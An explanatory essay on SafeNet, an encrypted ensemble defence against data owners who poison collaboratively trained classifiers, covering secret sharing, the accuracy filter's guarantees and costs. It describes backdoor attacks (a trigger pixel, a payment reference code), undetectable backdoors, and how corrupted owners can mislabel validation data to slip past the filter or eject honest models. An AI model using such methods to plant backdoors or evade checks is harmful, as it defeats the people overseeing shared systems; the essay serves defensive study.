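# Efficient filtering of corrupted data owners in collaboratively trained model ensembles

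## Collaborative training, poisoning and the job of a filter

In collaborative machine learning, several organisations build a classifier together without sharing their records with one another. Each organisation that contributes data or a model is a data owner. In one version, every owner trains a model on its own records, and the models then vote on each new case. A set of models that votes like this is an ensemble. The owners cannot vouch for one another, and an attacker who gains control of one owner can poison its contribution by tampering with the data or the model so that the joint system gives wrong answers on cases the attacker chooses. A filter tests the contributions and leaves out the ones that fail. Because the owners usually want to keep their models secret as well as their records, the filter has to work under encryption, where each test takes a lot of computation.

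Banks, for example, have reason to train models together, because a fraud that runs through several banks leaves only part of its trail in each, and privacy law keeps them from simply merging their customer files. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, ran trials with 13 financial institutions in which a joint model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. The trials used ten million artificial transactions, and tests on real ones were still to come, so the gain may differ on actual payments. If an attacker broke into one of the 13 institutions and edited its training records, the joint model could learn to approve any payment carrying a certain reference code. The model would still appear to work well, and the other 12 institutions would be exposed to the same fraud.

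### Computing on data that no server can see

The usual tool for keeping the records secret is secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let several servers compute on data none of them can see. The owners, possibly dozens of them, send their material to a small group of servers and can then go offline. The group is small partly because computing time and network traffic often grow faster than the number of servers, as De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK*, a survey of MPC protocols. The common software also works best with two or three servers.

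The underlying technique is secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces, one per server. Suppose a bank wants to share the number 42 among three servers using arithmetic modulo 100, which keeps only the last two digits. It draws two random numbers, 17 and 88, and sends one to each of the first two servers. The third server gets 37, because 17 + 88 + 37 = 142, which is 42 modulo 100. If two servers combine their pieces, every possible secret is still equally likely. *LRD-MPC* (2026) points out that this additive scheme keeps the secret safe as long as one server remains uncorrupted. Other schemes need only some of the pieces to rebuild the value, so they tolerate fewer corrupted servers.

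Servers can add shared numbers with very little computation and without exchanging messages. If a second bank shares the number 30 as 55, 61 and 14, each server adds the two pieces it holds, and the three results are 72, 49 and 51. These sum to 172, or 72 modulo 100, which is 42 + 30.

Multiplication does not work that way, because the product of two sums contains cross terms: the first server's piece of one number times the second server's piece of the other, which no single server can compute. The standard way round this is the Beaver triple, and *PRECAD* (2021) writes out the algebra. Before any data arrive, the servers obtain shares of three numbers a, b and c, random except that c = ab, and unknown to all of them. To multiply x by y they publish their shares of x − a and y − b, so that everyone learns the two differences, d and e. The differences give nothing away, since a and b are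 random and serve only once. Each server can then work out its share of the product from the identity

xy = de + db + ea + c.

With x = 6, y = 7 and the triple 2, 4, 8, the differences are d = 4 and e = 3, and the sum is 12 + 16 + 6 + 8 = 42. Each multiplication uses up one triple and takes one round of messages.

Comparisons take more work. None of the pieces 17, 88 and 37 shows whether the secret is large or small, so the servers have to convert the number into shares of its separate bits or switch to garbled circuits, a technique that encrypts a whole logical circuit at once. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) names these as the two common methods. Sorting repeats the same kind of bit-level work many times. The servers typically compute divisions and square roots through a series of multiplications that gets closer to the answer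 at each step.

The relative speed of these operations varies with the protocol and the network. De Viti and colleagues timed some two dozen protocols on comparison, sorting, inner products and matrix multiplication, and the fastest protocol changed with the task and the available bandwidth. In *SoK*, a survey of encrypted collaborative learning, Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) ran several protocols for drawing random noise and found them about a hundred times slower over a wide-area network than over a local one, because every message took longer to arrive.

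Running one model on one example inside MPC is called a secure prediction. It consists of multiplications throughout the model, comparisons between the layers of a neural network, and more comparisons at the end to pick the winning class. Secure predictions are the natural unit for measuring the work of a filter that tests models on examples.

The servers themselves may misbehave. Semi-honest security protects against servers that follow the protocol but snoop on the data they handle. Malicious security also protects against servers that deviate from the protocol, typically by attaching a check value to every share so that tampering can be detected. It has more overhead than semi-honest security.

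### Why encryption does not stop poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An availability attack lowers the model's overall accuracy, which anyone monitoring it will usually notice. Targeted and backdoor attacks are harder to catch. A targeted attack changes the model's answers on a few inputs chosen in advance. A backdoor attack makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a trigger pattern is present, such as the reference code in the bank example, and behave normally otherwise. The first published backdoor, BadNets in 2017, used a small patch in the image as its trigger. To exploit a backdoor, the attacker must also control some later inputs in order to insert the trigger. NIST also lists model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model directly rather than through the training data.

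Malicious security protects against servers that break the protocol, but not against owners who submit false data. A corrupted owner can follow the protocol and hand in a well-formed dataset with some false labels, and the servers will train on it. Designers of MPC systems have mostly left dishonest inputs out of scope. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025), for instance, assumes well-formed inputs and excludes owners who forge data to make the protocol leak private information, "in line with related works".

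Encryption makes poisoned data harder to remove. The usual remedy is to look through the data for odd examples and delete them, but here the servers hold only random-looking numbers. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, give this as a reason why private training raises the risk of poisoning.

*SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) shows that a single corrupted owner can backdoor a jointly trained model. In one experiment, 20 owners held images of the digits 1 and 7, and one model was trained on all their data under MPC. The corrupted owner added 100 images of a 1 with the top-left pixel turned white, labelled as 7. The model then classified all 100 of the attacker's target images as 7, while its accuracy on clean images stayed near 99%. A targeted attack by one owner succeeded on 98% of the chosen examples, but it reduced the model's accuracy by about 10%, which a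 careful operator might have noticed. The backdoor also succeeded every time against a neural network trained on pictures of clothing, with ten owners.

These are small models and standard research datasets. NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, and the incidents it documents (Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter, the VirusTotal malware service) all involved systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them. A consortium of banks is a different kind of target, and the concern about it is based on laboratory demonstrations.

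In Chaudhari and colleagues' threat model, a single adversary controls at most t of the m data owners and at most T of the N servers. The corrupted owners can coordinate, but they take no further part after submitting their shares. The experiments use two, three or four servers, one of which is corrupted.

### Pooled data, federated learning and ensembles

How far one corrupted owner can reach depends on what the owners contribute.

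In the first arrangement, which Chaudhari and colleagues attacked, the owners share their records with the servers, which train a single model on the combined data. Nobody sees the records, the intermediate steps or, if the owners prefer, the finished model. However, all the training happens inside MPC, which Capano and colleagues found can be a thousand times slower than training in the clear. The combined data also includes any poisoned records, so every prediction comes from a model that learned from them.

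In federated learning, which Swift used in its trials, participants train a shared model without handing over their records. In each of many rounds, every participant computes an update on its own data, and a central server averages the updates and sends back the result. Averaging relies on addition, which takes little computation, and Capano and colleagues put federated learning at about ten times the speed of encrypted pooled training. But averaging doesn't limit how much any one participant can change the model. If m participants send updates and one of them multiplies its own by m, the division by m cancels, and that update enters the shared model at full strength. *SAFEFL* (Gehlhar, Marx and colleagues, 2023) includes this kind of scaling among the attacks it tests.

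The obvious way to catch poisoning in federated learning is to inspect each participant's update, but this conflicts with privacy. Updates can leak private data, so many systems use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. In one common method, each pair of participants agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum. The inspection can instead be done inside MPC. Gehlhar and colleagues measured the overhead on a federated linear classifier (not an ensemble) for phone data from 30 people. With three semi-honest servers, 50 rounds of plain averaging took about 1 gigabyte of traffic and 0.12 hours. A robust rule, which weights each update by its agreement with one computed on a small trusted dataset, took about 16 gigabytes and 0.27 hours.

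Chaudhari and colleagues take a third approach, an ensemble. Each owner trains a complete model locally, at ordinary speed and without encryption, and sends shares of it to the servers once. For every new case, the servers run all the models inside MPC and return the class with the most votes. Poisoned records can damage only their owner's model. However badly an attacker tampers with that model, it still casts one vote for one class, and the attacker can't give that vote more weight.

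Earlier defences split a single central dataset into parts and trained an ensemble with one model per part. An attacker who scatters poisoned examples through the dataset may reach many of the parts. When each part belongs to a separate owner, the attacker has to corrupt another owner to gain another vote.

The ensemble has drawbacks. Each model learns from only one owner's records, so the ensemble may miss a pattern that emerges only across several banks. Each new case requires m secure predictions, compared with one for a single model. A corrupted owner can also submit any model it likes, including one that no honest training run would produce, which is a stronger attack than adding bad records to a pool. If the data are non-iid, meaning their distribution differs between owners, some honest owners may submit poor models.

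### What a filter has to do

Giving each owner one vote limits the damage, but t corrupted votes can still decide a close case, so there is reason to filter before voting. The servers hold shares of m contributions, at most t of which come from corrupted owners, and nobody knows which ones. The filter has to remove the harmful contributions and keep the honest ones by assigning each a 1 (keep) or a 0 (leave out). It should also reveal as little as possible about the owners' data and models and use as little secure computation as possible.

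Keeping honest models matters as much as removing corrupted ones. Suppose that, for an input with two possible answers, the models that pass the filter include g honest ones that are right, w honest ones that are wrong, and c corrupted ones that all vote for the wrong answer. The ensemble is right when g > w + c. Removing a corrupted model lowers c by one, and removing an honest model that was right lowers g by one, so the two removals cancel out. Suppose there are 20 owners, five of them corrupted, with 12 honest models right and three wrong. The unfiltered vote is correct, 12 to 8. A filter that removes two corrupted models and six of the honest models that were right leaves a 6 to 6 tie, which is worse than not filtering.

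An ensemble can protect its predictions without identifying the corrupted data owners, though discussions of filtering often conflate these two aims. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that their ensemble answers correctly with high probability even if every corrupted model passes the filter, as long as there are enough accurate honest models to outvote the corrupted ones. When the filter does reject a model, its owner stays hidden. The keep-or-drop marks remain in secret-shared form, and the servers multiply each model's vote by its mark, so a rejected model's vote counts as zero without any server learning whose model it was.

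Identifying culprits requires stronger evidence. Rose and colleagues try to identify them for a single model trained on pooled data, not an ensemble. They start from one wrong answer observed after deployment and rank the owners by their apparent responsibility for it. Because a false accusation could have legal consequences for an innocent owner, they judge their method by how many culprits it finds while keeping false alarms rare. They score whole owners rather than individual records because record-level scores could reveal whether a particular person's data was in the training set.

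An accuracy filter cannot establish why a model scores badly. As Chaudhari and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker may have poisoned the model, or its owner may hold unrepresentative data. A children's hospital in a consortium of general hospitals might fail the test every time. Leaving its model out of the vote could well be sensible, but the low score would not be evidence of sabotage.

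## The accuracy filter and the majority vote

Chaudhari and colleagues presented SafeNet at an IEEE conference on secure machine learning in February 2023. Before the vote, the servers test every owner's model on examples pooled from all the owners. Chaudhari and colleagues prove separate guarantees for this filter and the vote. The filter's guarantee covers only honest models, so the defence against an attacker depends on the vote.

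### From local models to a vote

Each owner sets aside some of its labelled records (10% in the experiments) for the validation set on which the servers test the models. It trains its model on the rest and secret-shares the model and the validation examples. An owner that cannot train a model itself can share its training records instead of a model, and the servers train the model inside MPC.

The servers run every model on every validation example. For each model, they count the predictions that match the labels and divide by the number of examples. The resulting accuracy is secret-shared, so none of the servers can read it. They then subtract the filtering threshold φ and run one secure comparison to get a secret pass bit, which is 1 (keep the model) if the accuracy exceeds φ and 0 (drop it) otherwise. Chaudhari and colleagues assume that all owners contribute the same number of validation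 examples. Otherwise, a corrupted owner could dominate the test by sending more examples than everyone else.

Each model's vote is a list with one entry per class, 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. The servers multiply this list by the model's pass bit and add the result to the total. With three classes, a model that predicted the second adds (0, 1, 0) if it passed and (0, 0, 0) if it failed. The client receives only the class with the largest total.

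### How many validation examples the filter needs

An honest model can fail the test by chance, or because corrupted owners have mislabelled their part of the validation set. Lemma 5 of the SafeNet paper gives a validation set size at which such a failure becomes unlikely. The lemma assumes that at most t of the m owners are corrupted, that the honest owners' examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that an honest model errs on such an example with probability at most p, where p < 1 − φ. The proof also assumes the worst case, in which the honest model gets every poisoned example wrong.

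In that worst case an honest model's expected score is (1 − t/m)(1 − p), and φ has to lie below it. The further below, the fewer examples the servers need. The lemma expresses the slack as

δ = ((1 − φ)m − t) / ((m − t)p) − 1,

which is the proportion by which a model's errors on honest examples could exceed their expected number before the model failed. The validation set then needs at least

(2 + δ) m ln(1/ε) / (δ² (m − t) p)

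examples, where ε is the failure probability that the owners are willing to accept.

Chaudhari and colleagues consider a case with ten owners, two of them corrupted, and a threshold of φ = 0.3. Their conditions require an honest error p below 0.375. The vote sets this limit; the filter alone would allow errors up to 0.625. At p = 0.375 an honest model can expect a score of at least 0.8 × 0.625 = 50%, well above the threshold. The slack δ is 2/3, and for a failure probability of 0.01 the formula gives just over 92 examples, so ten from each owner are enough. More accurate models need fewer examples; at p = 0.2 the formula gives 27.

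The lemma covers all honest models at once, but its proof mistakenly bounds the chance of failure for only one of them. With eight honest models, the chance that at least one fails could be up to eight times as large. Dividing ε by eight fixes this and raises the required number of validation examples from 93 to 134. The mistake hardly matters in practice, because the inequality behind the formula is very loose. With 100 validation examples, an honest model with an error of 0.375 fails less than once in 25,000 times.

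The assumption of a single distribution matters more, because the lemma does not protect an honest owner with unusual records, such as the children's hospital among general hospitals.

### What the vote guarantees

Theorem 6 bounds the probability that the ensemble classifies a new case correctly. It keeps the conditions of Lemma 5 and adds that the honest models' errors are independent of one another. It also supposes that every corrupted model has passed the filter and votes for the wrong answer. The ensemble then fails if the number of honest errors plus t reaches half of m. For the correct votes to form a majority on average, t has to be smaller than

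m(1 − 2p) / (2(1 − p)).

If honest models never erred this would be half the owners. If they err one time in five it is 37.5% of them.

Under these conditions the ensemble is right with probability at least

(1 − ε)(1 − exp(−δ′²μ′ / (2 + δ′))),

where μ′ = (m − t)p is the expected number of honest errors and δ′ = (m − 2t)/(2μ′) − 1 is the slack in the vote.

For the same ten owners with two corrupted and p = 0.2, μ′ is 1.6, δ′ is 0.875, and the exponential is 0.653. The guarantee is then 0.99 × 0.347, or about 34%, which looks low for a group in which each honest model is right 80% of the time.

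The exact probability that the ten models reach a correct majority explains most of the shortfall. Two votes are always wrong, so the ensemble needs at least six correct votes from the eight honest models, which means at most two of them can err. Under the binomial distribution, the probabilities of zero, one and two errors are 0.168, 0.336 and 0.294, which add up to about 80%.

The theorem relies on a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent events far exceeds its mean. The bound shrinks exponentially as the mean grows, but here the mean is only 1.6 errors, so the bound is still loose. The true chance of three or more errors among the honest owners is 20%, while the bound gives 65% and its sharpest form gives 52%. If the proportions stay fixed, the exponent grows in proportion to m, so the theorem becomes useful for large groups. With 100 owners, 20 of them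 corrupted, it guarantees 98%, and the exact figure is above 99.9%. A consortium as small as the 13 institutions in Swift's trials would do better to add up the binomial terms, which gives the exact probability.

Keeping the honest error below 0.375 is also too weak a standard. Just below that limit, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, and the exact chance of a correct majority is 37%. Chaudhari and colleagues took the example's settings from their experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. In that experiment, a single owner's model was right about 72% of the time. At that accuracy, the theorem guarantees a roughly 10% chance of a correct majority, and the exact chance is 59%.

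With one owner planting a backdoor, the measured accuracy was 84%. Two of the theorem's worst-case assumptions help explain the gap. A backdoored model still classifies ordinary pictures correctly. And with ten classes, the honest models' mistakes are often spread over several wrong answers, so the right answer can get the most votes without a majority.

Tolerating corrupted owners loses much of the accuracy that owners gain by voting together. Ten independent honest models, each with an error of 0.2, would reach 97% accuracy by majority vote. If two of the ten votes are hostile, the exact accuracy is 80%, no better than that of a single honest model.

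### When honest models make the same mistakes

Both the theorem and the exact calculation assume independent errors, which is the assumption most likely to fail. The same issue arises in political theory with jury theorems, which describe when a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. The classic version requires each voter to be right more often than not and the votes to be independent. Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, calls the independence assumption "highly problematic".

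SafeNet's results conflict with the assumption that the models' errors are independent. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 20 owners' models were each right about 80% of the time, and their vote was right 89.5% of the time. Independent errors would have put the vote above 99%. If every model had an error of 0.2, even the loose bound of Theorem 6 would guarantee 91% with no corrupted owners, which is more than the ensemble achieved. The likely reason is that some digits are hard for logistic regression, the simple type of model used here, so most of the models misread the same ones. A single model trained on the pooled records also reached about 89%.

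*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) measured how often different models err on the same examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, models of similar design had strongly correlated errors, while logistic regression's errors were weakly to moderately correlated with those of the other models. Correlations were more widespread among eight language models fine-tuned on financial news, which the researchers attribute to the models' similar architecture. These models shared their training data. Training on separate owners' records should make the errors somewhat less alike, but owners lose part of that benefit if they all use the same model design.

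Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models were wrong, 97.5% of the pairs agreed more than a third of the time, the rate expected from random choice. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. The study tested language models, not small classifiers trained by separate owners, but it gives some reason to doubt that honest owners' models will spread their mistakes across different wrong answers.

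Correlated errors do the most harm in large ensembles. Suppose that a fifth of all cases are hard, and that an honest model errs on 80% of the hard cases and 5% of the easy ones. Its average error is still 0.2. With ten owners, two of them corrupted, the vote is right about 80% of the time, which is close to the result for independent errors. With 100 owners, 20 of them corrupted, the vote would be right more than 99.9% of the time if errors were independent, but with these correlated errors it is still right only about 80% of the time. The ensemble gets the hard cases wrong however many models vote, so recruiting more owners of the same kind does not help.

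### What gets past the filter

Lemma 5 bounds how often an honest model fails the test, but the paper gives no bound on how often a corrupted model passes it, and Theorem 6 assumes that all of them do. In the theorem's formula, the filter appears only as the factor 1 − ε, the chance that it removes no honest models. Without a filter, this factor would be 1 and the guarantee would be slightly stronger. The filter can remove plainly bad models, but the theorem doesn't account for this benefit.

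A backdoored model can still score well on clean data. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that a model trained only on poisoned examples would score low and be easy to filter, so their attacker trains the model on clean and poisoned records together. The honest owners' validation examples do not contain the trigger, so the test does not activate the backdoor. If an honest model and a backdoored one both score 90%, the filter cannot separate them at any value of φ.

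Corrupted owners can also raise their models' measured accuracy, because they choose their own validation examples and can label them to match their models' predictions. In the ten-owner case, two corrupted owners supply a fifth of the validation set, which gives each corrupted model 20 percentage points of accuracy. To pass the filter at φ = 0.3, each model then needs just over 12.5% accuracy on the honest owners' examples, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

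For p = 0.2, an honest model scores 64% in the worst case, so owners could raise the threshold φ to 0.6. But the margin would be smaller, and Lemma 5 would then require about 1,040 validation examples instead of 27. A corrupted model would need 50% accuracy on the honest examples to pass, so the filter would still accept any backdoored model that works normally when its backdoor isn't triggered.

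The same difficulty arises in *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025), a federated learning system that checks each participant's update on other participants' private data. Its threat model allows corrupted participants to craft the validation data as well as the updates. The paper did not test an ensemble of separately trained models, but an attacker has the same opportunity wherever participants supply the examples used to evaluate one another.

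There are theoretical reasons to doubt that a better test could find the backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any classifier. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody who can only query the model can efficiently detect the change. For one family of training algorithms, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who can inspect the weights and the training data.

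*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) puts a limit on such results. If an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training data, a defender can reconstruct the trigger condition, provided the defender can read the whole model and has as many labelled examples of the condition as the attacker used. The argument is that the defender can learn to recognise triggers through the same training procedure as the model. This offers little help to SafeNet, because the servers normally have no examples of the trigger, and a corrupted owner who trains its own model can alter the weights or the randomness of the training as well as the labels.

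Chaudhari and colleagues cite the 2022 result as a reason to rely on the vote, which limits the damage even from an undetectable backdoor.

### Certifying a single answer

Theorem 6 gives an average over new cases. For one particular case the servers can do better by looking at the votes themselves. SafeNet's certified prediction takes the number of votes for the winning class, c₁, and for the runner-up, c₂, and computes

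t = ⌈(c₁ − c₂)/2⌉ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The answer stays the same if up to t owners are corrupted.

If 20 models split 14 to 6, then t is 3. A corrupted owner can do the most damage by switching its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Three such changes make the vote 11 to 9, and a fourth makes it a tie. The rule needs no assumption about how accurate the models are or whether their errors are independent. It certifies only that the answer is stable, so 14 honest models that share a mistake get the same certificate as 14 that are right.

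Before SafeNet, Levine and Feizi (2020) used the same idea in *Deep Partition Aggregation* for a single dataset split into parts, with one model per part. A fixed rule assigns each training example to its part, so adding or removing one example affects only one model. Their certificate also accounts for ties, which go to the class with the lower index. A 14 to 6 vote therefore tolerates four changed models if the winner has the lower index and three if it does not.

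Levine and Feizi measure their certificate in training examples. On MNIST, at least half of the test images kept a certified answer against more than 500 inserted images, and on CIFAR-10 against nine. SafeNet's certificate instead counts whole owners, however many examples each one poisons.

But the certificate accounts only for the votes that corrupted owners cast, and those owners also supply part of the validation set, which decides whose models may vote. Three corrupted owners out of 20 contribute 15% of the validation examples. If they mislabel all of those examples, an honest model that would have scored 60% could drop to 51% and lose its vote if φ is 0.55. In the earlier 14 to 6 vote, the three corrupted owners can change the count to 11 to 9 by switching their votes. If their false labels also remove three honest models that voted for the certified answer, that answer loses 8 to 9.

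The proof of SafeNet's certificate does not account for this route. The owners can block it by choosing φ and the validation set size so that Lemma 5 protects the honest models, but the certificate then holds only with high probability and under the lemma's assumptions. A separate set of trusted validation examples would also block it, if the owners had one.

Publishing the exact gap between the top two classes reveals information about the owners' models. SafeNet can add random noise to the vote counts to provide differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single owner from the output. With few owners, the noise is large compared with the votes. At a privacy parameter of 1, the noise alone would reverse a 14 to 6 vote between two classes about 3% of the time. The noise also makes the certificate probabilistic.

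Counting votes discards information about how confident each model is. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles of separately trained models that return a probability for every class. Its setting has no filter or encryption, and any minority of the models may return false probabilities. Replacing the ordinary average with a robust one, such as a trimmed mean, keeps the result close to the average of the honest models' probabilities, but even a tiny shift can change which class ranks first.

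The paper's theorem for the trimmed mean guarantees that corruption cannot change the answer if the top class's lead is large enough compared with the disagreement among the models. With four corrupted models out of 17, the lead must be at least about 5.6 times the standard deviation of the models' probabilities. For models that cast plain votes, this condition is much stricter than counting the votes. A 13 to 4 split fails it, although the top class would still win 9 to 8 if four votes switched.

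Dhasade and colleagues got better results by training a neural network to combine the probabilities. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with four of 17 models corrupted, the network's accuracy under the worst of five attacks was 47.4%. Training it against simulated attacks and adding the trimmed mean raised this to 68.0%. On CIFAR-10, the same measures raised accuracy from 46.0% to 51.4%.

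### How the attacks fared

Chaudhari and colleagues ran the same attacks against SafeNet as against pooled training. The targeted attacks, on 100 images each, came in two versions. One targeted images that another model had classified correctly with high confidence, and the other targeted images on which that model was unsure. The table gives the attacker's success rate with one corrupted owner.

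| Task | Owners | Backdoor, pooled training | Backdoor, SafeNet | Low-confidence targets, pooled training | Low-confidence targets, SafeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 20 | 100% | 0% | 94% | 21% |
| All ten digits | 20 | 100% | 4% | 90% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 32% |

On the digits 1 and 7, the backdoor's success rate stayed at 0% with up to nine of the 20 owners corrupted. The models are about 99% accurate on this easy task, so eleven honest votes should beat nine corrupted ones almost every time. A hypothetical attacker who could corrupt a different set of owners for each image did about equally well, so the attacks tested were close to the worst possible.

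In the ten-owner case with φ = 0.3, the filter removed no honest models. The backdoor succeeded no more often with three corrupted owners than with one, although the analysis covers only two corrupted owners. The paper reports success rates for the filter and vote together, so they do not show how many corrupted models the filter caught or whether the vote alone would have done as well.

High-confidence targets were nearly as safe as backdoored images. On Fashion-MNIST, one corrupted owner failed on every high-confidence target. Low-confidence targets are more vulnerable because the honest models already disagree about them, so a single vote can change the result. The 32% figure somewhat overstates the attacker's power, since the models get some of these images wrong without any attack. The figure was higher with smaller networks, at 38% with one hidden layer and 46% with two.

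An attacker who can choose its targets would presumably look for such cases, which in the bank example would be payments on which the honest models are split. Rose and colleagues, who include two of SafeNet's three authors, later listed ensemble training among the measures that stop certain attacks but "cannot prevent all forms of data poisoning".

The margins are smaller on harder tasks. For CIFAR-10, ten owners started from the same network, already trained on a large public set of photographs, and each trained only the last layer on its own records. The ensemble reached 62.8% accuracy, close to the 65% of a single model trained on the combined data. Its accuracy fell to 51.9% when it had to tolerate one corrupted owner and to 39.8% when it had to tolerate two. A single owner's model had 54% accuracy, so an owner who was sure of its own records would have done slightly better alone than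 in an ensemble that had to tolerate one corrupted member. This comparison assumes the strongest attacker the ensemble has to tolerate, and a real one may be weaker.

The shared starting network also brings a new risk. Chaudhari and colleagues note that their guarantees hold only if nobody has tampered with it. A backdoor in the shared part could affect all ten models, and then the vote would offer no protection, even if every owner were honest.

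## What the accuracy filter costs and how it can be trimmed

The servers run each of the m models on all V validation examples, so the filter takes m × V secure predictions, plus one comparison per model against the threshold φ. With ten owners and 6,000 examples, that is 60,000 secure predictions and ten comparisons. The predictions therefore account for almost all of the work.

If each owner contributes n examples, V equals mn and the work grows as m²n. With ten examples per owner, expanding a consortium from 10 to 100 owners increases the work a hundredfold, from 1,000 secure predictions to 100,000.

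This growth isn't statistically necessary. Under Lemma 5, the size of the validation set depends on the share of owners who are corrupted, not on the number of owners. Protecting all the honest models at once does make it grow slowly with the number of owners. In the earlier case with a fifth of the owners corrupted, the corrected figure rises from 134 examples for ten owners to 180 for 100. Two examples from each of the 100 owners would then be enough, and the filter would need 20,000 secure predictions.

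### The measured cost

Chaudhari and colleagues timed SafeNet on Fashion-MNIST with ten owners, a neural network with three hidden layers, and four servers with malicious security. The owners had already trained their models in the clear, so the servers only had to run the filter, which took 356 seconds and 76 gigabytes of traffic. Pooled training under the same protocol took 1,392 seconds and 280 gigabytes for one epoch (one pass through the training data). Training usually takes at least ten epochs, which would take 39 times as long as the filter and send about 37 times as much data (the paper rounds this down to 36).

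Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training images, and the owners set aside a tenth of them, so V is about 6,000 and the filter needs about 60,000 secure predictions. Each takes roughly 5.9 milliseconds and 1.3 megabytes. With three semi-honest servers, the filter took 157 seconds and 41 gigabytes, or 2.6 milliseconds and 0.7 megabytes per secure prediction.

Most of the traffic comes from the comparisons inside the neural network. The four servers exchanged 27, 52 and 76 gigabytes with one, two and three hidden layers, so each extra layer of 128 nodes added about 25 gigabytes. The first hidden layer has six times as many weights as each later one but added hardly any more traffic. *PIGEON* (Harth-Kitzerow, Wang et al., 2025), which presents a framework for fast secure inference, explains why. In many protocols, the servers can compute a sum of products of any length with a single message, but each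 node's activation function requires its own comparison.

Using a smaller network is therefore an easy way to shorten filtering. With one hidden layer instead of three, SafeNet's filter took 153 seconds rather than 356, and the ensemble was just as accurate (about 84%). However, targeted attacks on low-confidence pictures succeeded somewhat more often.

The advantage over pooled training also shrinks as owners join. The filter runs a tenth of the data through every owner's model, while an epoch of pooled training runs all the data through one model. With ten owners, the filter took about a quarter as long as one epoch. If its running time grows in proportion to the number of owners, it would take as long as one epoch with about 40 owners and ten epochs with about 400. On a dataset of personal incomes with 20 owners and three semi-honest servers, the filter generated 1.3 gigabytes of traffic,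 compared with 0.9 gigabytes for an epoch of pooled training.

SafeNet's speed advantage shrinks much faster when some owners cannot train their own models. When two of the ten Fashion-MNIST owners left their training to the servers, SafeNet ran only 1.82 times as fast as pooled training.

The choice of security model can affect the filter's cost more than any of the above. The table shows this cost for logistic regression on the digits 1 and 7, with 20 owners.

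| Servers | Security | Filter, time | Filter, traffic | One pooled epoch, time | One pooled epoch, traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Semi-honest | 57.4 s | 38.0 GB | 151.8 s | 65.6 GB |
| 3 | Semi-honest | 0.54 s | 0.15 GB | 2.6 s | 0.35 GB |
| 3 | Malicious | 9.4 s | 1.5 GB | 32.5 s | 2.3 GB |
| 4 | Malicious | 1.1 s | 0.28 GB | 5.3 s | 0.66 GB |

With only two servers, one of which may be corrupted, there is no honest majority, so the servers must prepare their random material, such as Beaver triples, with much heavier cryptography. A third server makes the filter about a hundred times faster. Adding malicious security with three servers multiplies the time by 17, but a fourth server reduces it to about twice the semi-honest figure. Four servers seem the best choice here, if the owners can find four operators, no two of whom will collude.

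All these times were measured on a local network and exclude the initial upload of models and data. Over a wide-area connection, traffic would account for more of the running time. Sending 76 gigabytes over a single 1-gigabit-per-second line takes ten minutes, nearly twice as long as the whole filter took in the experiment.

### The cost of later queries

The servers run the filter once but the ensemble on every query. On Fashion-MNIST, Chaudhari and colleagues measured 26 milliseconds per query for SafeNet and 3.5 milliseconds for a single pooled model. The SafeNet figure is probably for three semi-honest servers, because ten models at 2.6 milliseconds each also take 26 milliseconds.

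The servers make mV secure predictions for the filter and mQ for the votes on Q queries. With 6,000 validation examples, the votes require more predictions than the filter after 6,000 queries. A group of banks that screened a million payments a day would reach that number in about nine minutes, so reducing the filter's computation would save almost nothing overall, and only reducing the computation for each vote would help. The filter's computation matters more to a group of hospitals that asks about a few rare cases a week, or to owners who often retrain and resubmit their models.

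Filtering does not reduce the work needed for each query, because the pass bits stay secret and the servers have to run the failed models too. If the filter rejected three models out of ten, revealing the bits would let the servers skip those three and save 30% of the work on each query.

But revealing the bits would also expose the owners who failed. An honest owner with unusual records would come under suspicion, and a corrupted owner would learn whether its poisoned model had passed, which would help it prepare the next one. The servers could avoid much of this by secretly shuffling the models before opening the bits. They would then learn how many models failed but not whose, if all the models have the same architecture. SafeNet doesn't do this, and the shuffle would add a one-time overhead.

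The owners may want to reveal at least the average score anyway, because they need it to decide whether to keep the ensemble. In one experiment with extremely uneven data, the models averaged only 17% on the validation set, and Chaudhari and colleagues recommend that owners in this position abandon the ensemble and train a pooled model. The average can't be traced to any one owner if the group is reasonably large.

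A different design leaves the models with their owners. In *MIOPE* (Maat, Davies and colleagues, 2025), a client sends an encrypted query to each owner, who runs their own model on it using homomorphic encryption, which allows computation directly on encrypted data. MPC then combines the answers without revealing the individual ones. In tests, ensembles of separately trained regression models were only marginally less accurate than a centrally trained one. The owners share the work of predicting, but they have to stay online. A filter would also give less assurance here, since an owner could pass the test with one model and answer later queries with another.

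### How many examples a test needs

The most direct way to speed up the filter is to use fewer validation examples. In the Fashion-MNIST case, Lemma 5 requires just over 92, about one sixty-fifth of the roughly 6,000 that the owners set aside. If running time were proportional to the number of examples, the four-server filter would take about six seconds instead of 356. The actual time would be somewhat higher because servers process large batches more efficiently.

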